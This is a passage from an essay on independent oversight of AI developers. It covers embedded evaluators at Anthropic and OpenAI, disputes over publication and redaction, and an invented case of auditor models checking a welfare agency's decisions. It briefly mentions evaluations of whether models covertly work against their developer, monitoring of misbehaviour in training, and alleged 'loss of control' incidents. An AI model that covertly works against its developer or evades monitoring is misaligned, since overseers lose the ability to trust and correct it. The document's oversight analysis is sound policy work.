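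Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The last exclusion matters because a model's design affects how much reasoning it can do without writing it down.

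OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the main arrangements at both companies.

| Assessor | What it examines | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic, which must approve the review |
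| Faculty at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Rights more limited than METR's, at an early stage |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
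| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI gives assessors valuable material. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models (checkpoints), depending on the assessment. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it may suggest others.

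An ordinary employee has far more freedom than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in the same story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right for this first phase, because an assessor who can examine only agreed claims may never learn about a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement, and talking to staff is one of the best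 ways to discover such problems.

### Who may publish

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. In the report, carried in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

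According to Reuters, the companies worried mainly that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. This concern is reasonable, since METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. But one safeguard under discussion, having company employees observe the evaluators at work, would make it hard for staff to speak frankly. METR has proposed private interviews instead.

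The terms for redactions matter most when a trade secret is also evidence of a risk. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted material. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove something simply because it is unfavourable. These protections are useful, but a reader who learns that a redaction is disputed still can't tell who is right. A judge or regulator who sees the original could settle the dispute, as data-protection authorities and courts already do with trade secrets under the GDPR.

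Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs, but without access to them, it would have to ask OpenAI. If few people knew about the gap, the question might expose the engineer.

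Employees may be especially cautious after OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers. Korbak, the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face inquiry, wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni, who had also helped investigate the incident, said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

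OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling information, not over safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had violated its policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside group. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but their opinion isn't evidence of what happened.

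Whichever side is right, employees who have to guess what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. A company can reduce the problem by giving staff written rules on what they may share, and a law can let them take dismissal disputes to an independent body.

### Who must respond

Even a fully published finding may have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about advanced models, including 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and described what might be a credible safety hazard. The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%).

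Companies may have fixed some of these faults without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the 86% doesn't measure how often they did nothing. But the public can't tell a silent repair from no repair, so accountability fails either way. The study found that governments did little more. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Casper and colleagues studied oversight in industries such as drugs, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and verifying the fixes. Parliament could give the hypothetical agency a timetable for these steps.

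| Duty | Deadline | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| The audit office publishes the finding | 10 working days after the auditor files it | The auditor may publish it |
| A named official accepts it, or rejects it with reasons | 30 days after publication | The agency must stop acting on recommendations of that kind |
| The agency reopens the affected cases | 90 days after publication | The agency must resume payments in those cases until it has reviewed them |
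| The audit office tests the repair on new files | 6 months after publication | The committee questions the head of the audit office in public |

The agency must be free to reject a finding, since auditors make mistakes. A rejection should contain enough evidence for the audit office's statistician to test it. If the agency claims that the deposits really were wages, for example, it should give her the payslips.

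### What the law requires

The European Commission has had the strongest of these powers since 2 August 2026, when it could start enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to source code. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

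These powers solve the selection problem better than the voluntary agreements do, because the developer neither chooses the experts nor decides whether they get access. But the Commission oversees the model's developer, so it won't decide whether the hypothetical claimant's deposit was back pay.

US state legislation on AI audits, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, should be read with the same choices in mind. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits. If developers can choose among several certifiers, the certifiers have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

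The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces bad publicity rather than a fine. The one-page text does not describe how to conduct the evaluations. The accord may still have had some influence, since OpenAI has cited it as one reason for its embedded assessments.

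Ordinary courts offer another route. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The court has not yet tested these claims. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not show a voluntary evaluator, but usually only after someone has suffered harm.

### How citizens can enter the process

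Most of these arrangements involve companies, evaluators and officials. Under the AI Act, anyone who believes someone has broken its rules can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to order an audit in response. The Act's specific right to complain to the Commission's AI Office about a general-purpose model belongs to companies that build products on the model.

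Parliament could give the invented agency's claimants a right to trigger an audit. The threshold has to be low. If 60 people a year lose money because of back pay and one in ten complains, there will be only six complaints. Such a small group could not gather 1,000 signatures for a petition, but five complaints about the same apparent mistake could be enough to trigger an audit. The audit office could start with a few dozen files and commission a full audit only if it found a pattern, which would limit the resources spent on frivolous requests.

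The published findings must also be useful to someone who has just lost her payments. The first page could explain that the system sometimes mistakes back pay for monthly wages, how many people this has affected, and how to ask for a review. Before publication, the audit office could show the page to ten claimants and ask each what she would do next. If three or more don't know, the office should rewrite the page. The detailed figures should be available too, so that a claimants' group can have its own expert check the summary.

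The official who answers for an audit finding must have the power to suspend the system. If the agency names a caseworker, she will take the blame for a threshold she didn't choose and can't change. The agency should instead name the director who approved the model's use, and publish that name before the system goes into service. Parliament should be able to call the director to explain a rejected finding. The consequences should depend on what the director did. A director who misses an obscure fault and repairs it promptly deserves better treatment than one who ignores two warnings.

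### Whether this gives auditors too much power

Critics can object that these rules replace one unaccountable expert with another. Pamuk's worry about expert intermediaries also applies to auditors, and an auditor model adds its developer's influence. The auditors decide which faults to look for and how many files to flag, and claimants can't vote them out. The field is also small. METR alone now examines both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistaken method could affect findings about both. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

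Parliament can answer much of the objection by limiting what a finding can do. In the invented agency, an auditor's finding can delay a stoppage or reopen a case, but it can't stop anyone's payments. A false alarm then takes up some staff time, and the agency pays a few extra days of benefits. The audit office can also dismiss an auditor that does badly on planted errors, and the committee can question the audit office.

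Auditors would still strongly influence which problems get attention. If all their tests concern income, officials may spend the year correcting income errors while the model misreads disability records. The committee can guard against this by having people reread a random sample of files without instructions from the auditors, and by continuing to accept complaints about faults that no auditor has reported. It can't remove the influence entirely, because somebody has to choose what to examine.

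### When two auditor models disagree

Suppose two auditors each read the files behind the agency's 10,000 recommendations. Each catches 80% of the 200 faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound files. Their misses have a correlation of 0.5, while their false alarms are unrelated. They would divide the files as follows.

| Verdicts | Faulty recommendations | Sound recommendations | Share that are faulty |
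|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the file | 144 | about 25 | 85% |
| Only one flags it | 32 | 931 | 3% |
| Neither flags it | 24 | about 8,845 | 0.3% |

The agency might be tempted to ignore the 963 split verdicts, since 97% of these files are sound. It would save about 480 hours of caseworkers' time, at half an hour per file, but 32 people would wrongly lose their payments. Asking a third model to break the tie could repeat an error that it shares with one of the first two. The agency could follow this rule instead:

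1. One objection is enough to send a file to a caseworker, and payments continue in the meantime.
2. Each auditor names the document or legal rule behind its verdict. The caseworker sees both verdicts but not which company supplied which auditor.
3. If they disagree about a fact, the caseworker opens the document and, if it is unclear, asks the claimant.
4. If they disagree about the meaning of a rule, the agency's lawyers decide. The agency publishes their answer and applies it to every file, though a tribunal can overrule it.
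5. If nobody can settle the question within 15 working days, the claimant keeps her payments, because the agency has to justify stopping them.
6. People also check a random sample of the files on which the auditors agreed.

The agency needs enough staff to meet the deadline. If caseworkers can review only 500 split verdicts a year, the agency should choose an auditor with fewer false alarms or recommend fewer stoppages, rather than tell caseworkers to spend fifteen minutes on each file.

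### From one finding to a reversed decision

In the invented case, the agency stops the claimant's €700 monthly payments at the start of April, before it has adopted any of these rules. Her letter cites an income above the limit, and she appeals. A claimants' group finds seven other people with similar letters, which is enough to request an audit under the law parliament passes in May.

The audit office assigns two auditors by lot to reread the recommendations made so far that year. One objects to the decision in the claimant's file, citing the letter about arrears, and finds nothing to show that the €1,900 deposit in March was a monthly wage. The other accepts the recommendation because the money came from an employer.

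Because of the disagreement, the file goes to a caseworker who has not worked on it before. She opens the letter and learns that the deposit was back pay for work the claimant did the previous year, before applying for benefits. That leaves a legal question, which the agency's lawyers answer by concluding that the rules count wages in the month they were earned. The agency publishes their answer.

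The audit office publishes the finding in July and names the director who must respond. The director rejects it, arguing that the model followed its instructions. The tribunal hears the claimant's appeal at the end of August. It compares the agency's file with her bank's records, reads the letter about arrears and interprets the rule for itself. It finds that her income was below the limit, without needing to decide which auditor is more reliable or whether the model's stated reasoning matched its actual reasoning. It reverses the decision and orders the agency to pay her €3,500 for the five missed months.

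The ruling formally decides only her case, but the director can no longer defend the rejection. The agency reopens 59 other cases in which the auditors found the same mistake, and repays the people who were entitled to their benefits. The company changes the model's instructions. In December, the audit office tests the new version on 100 back-pay files that neither the agency nor the company has seen. The model misreads four, compared with 31 before the change. The director has to report both numbers to the committee, and caseworkers still check every back-pay file by hand.
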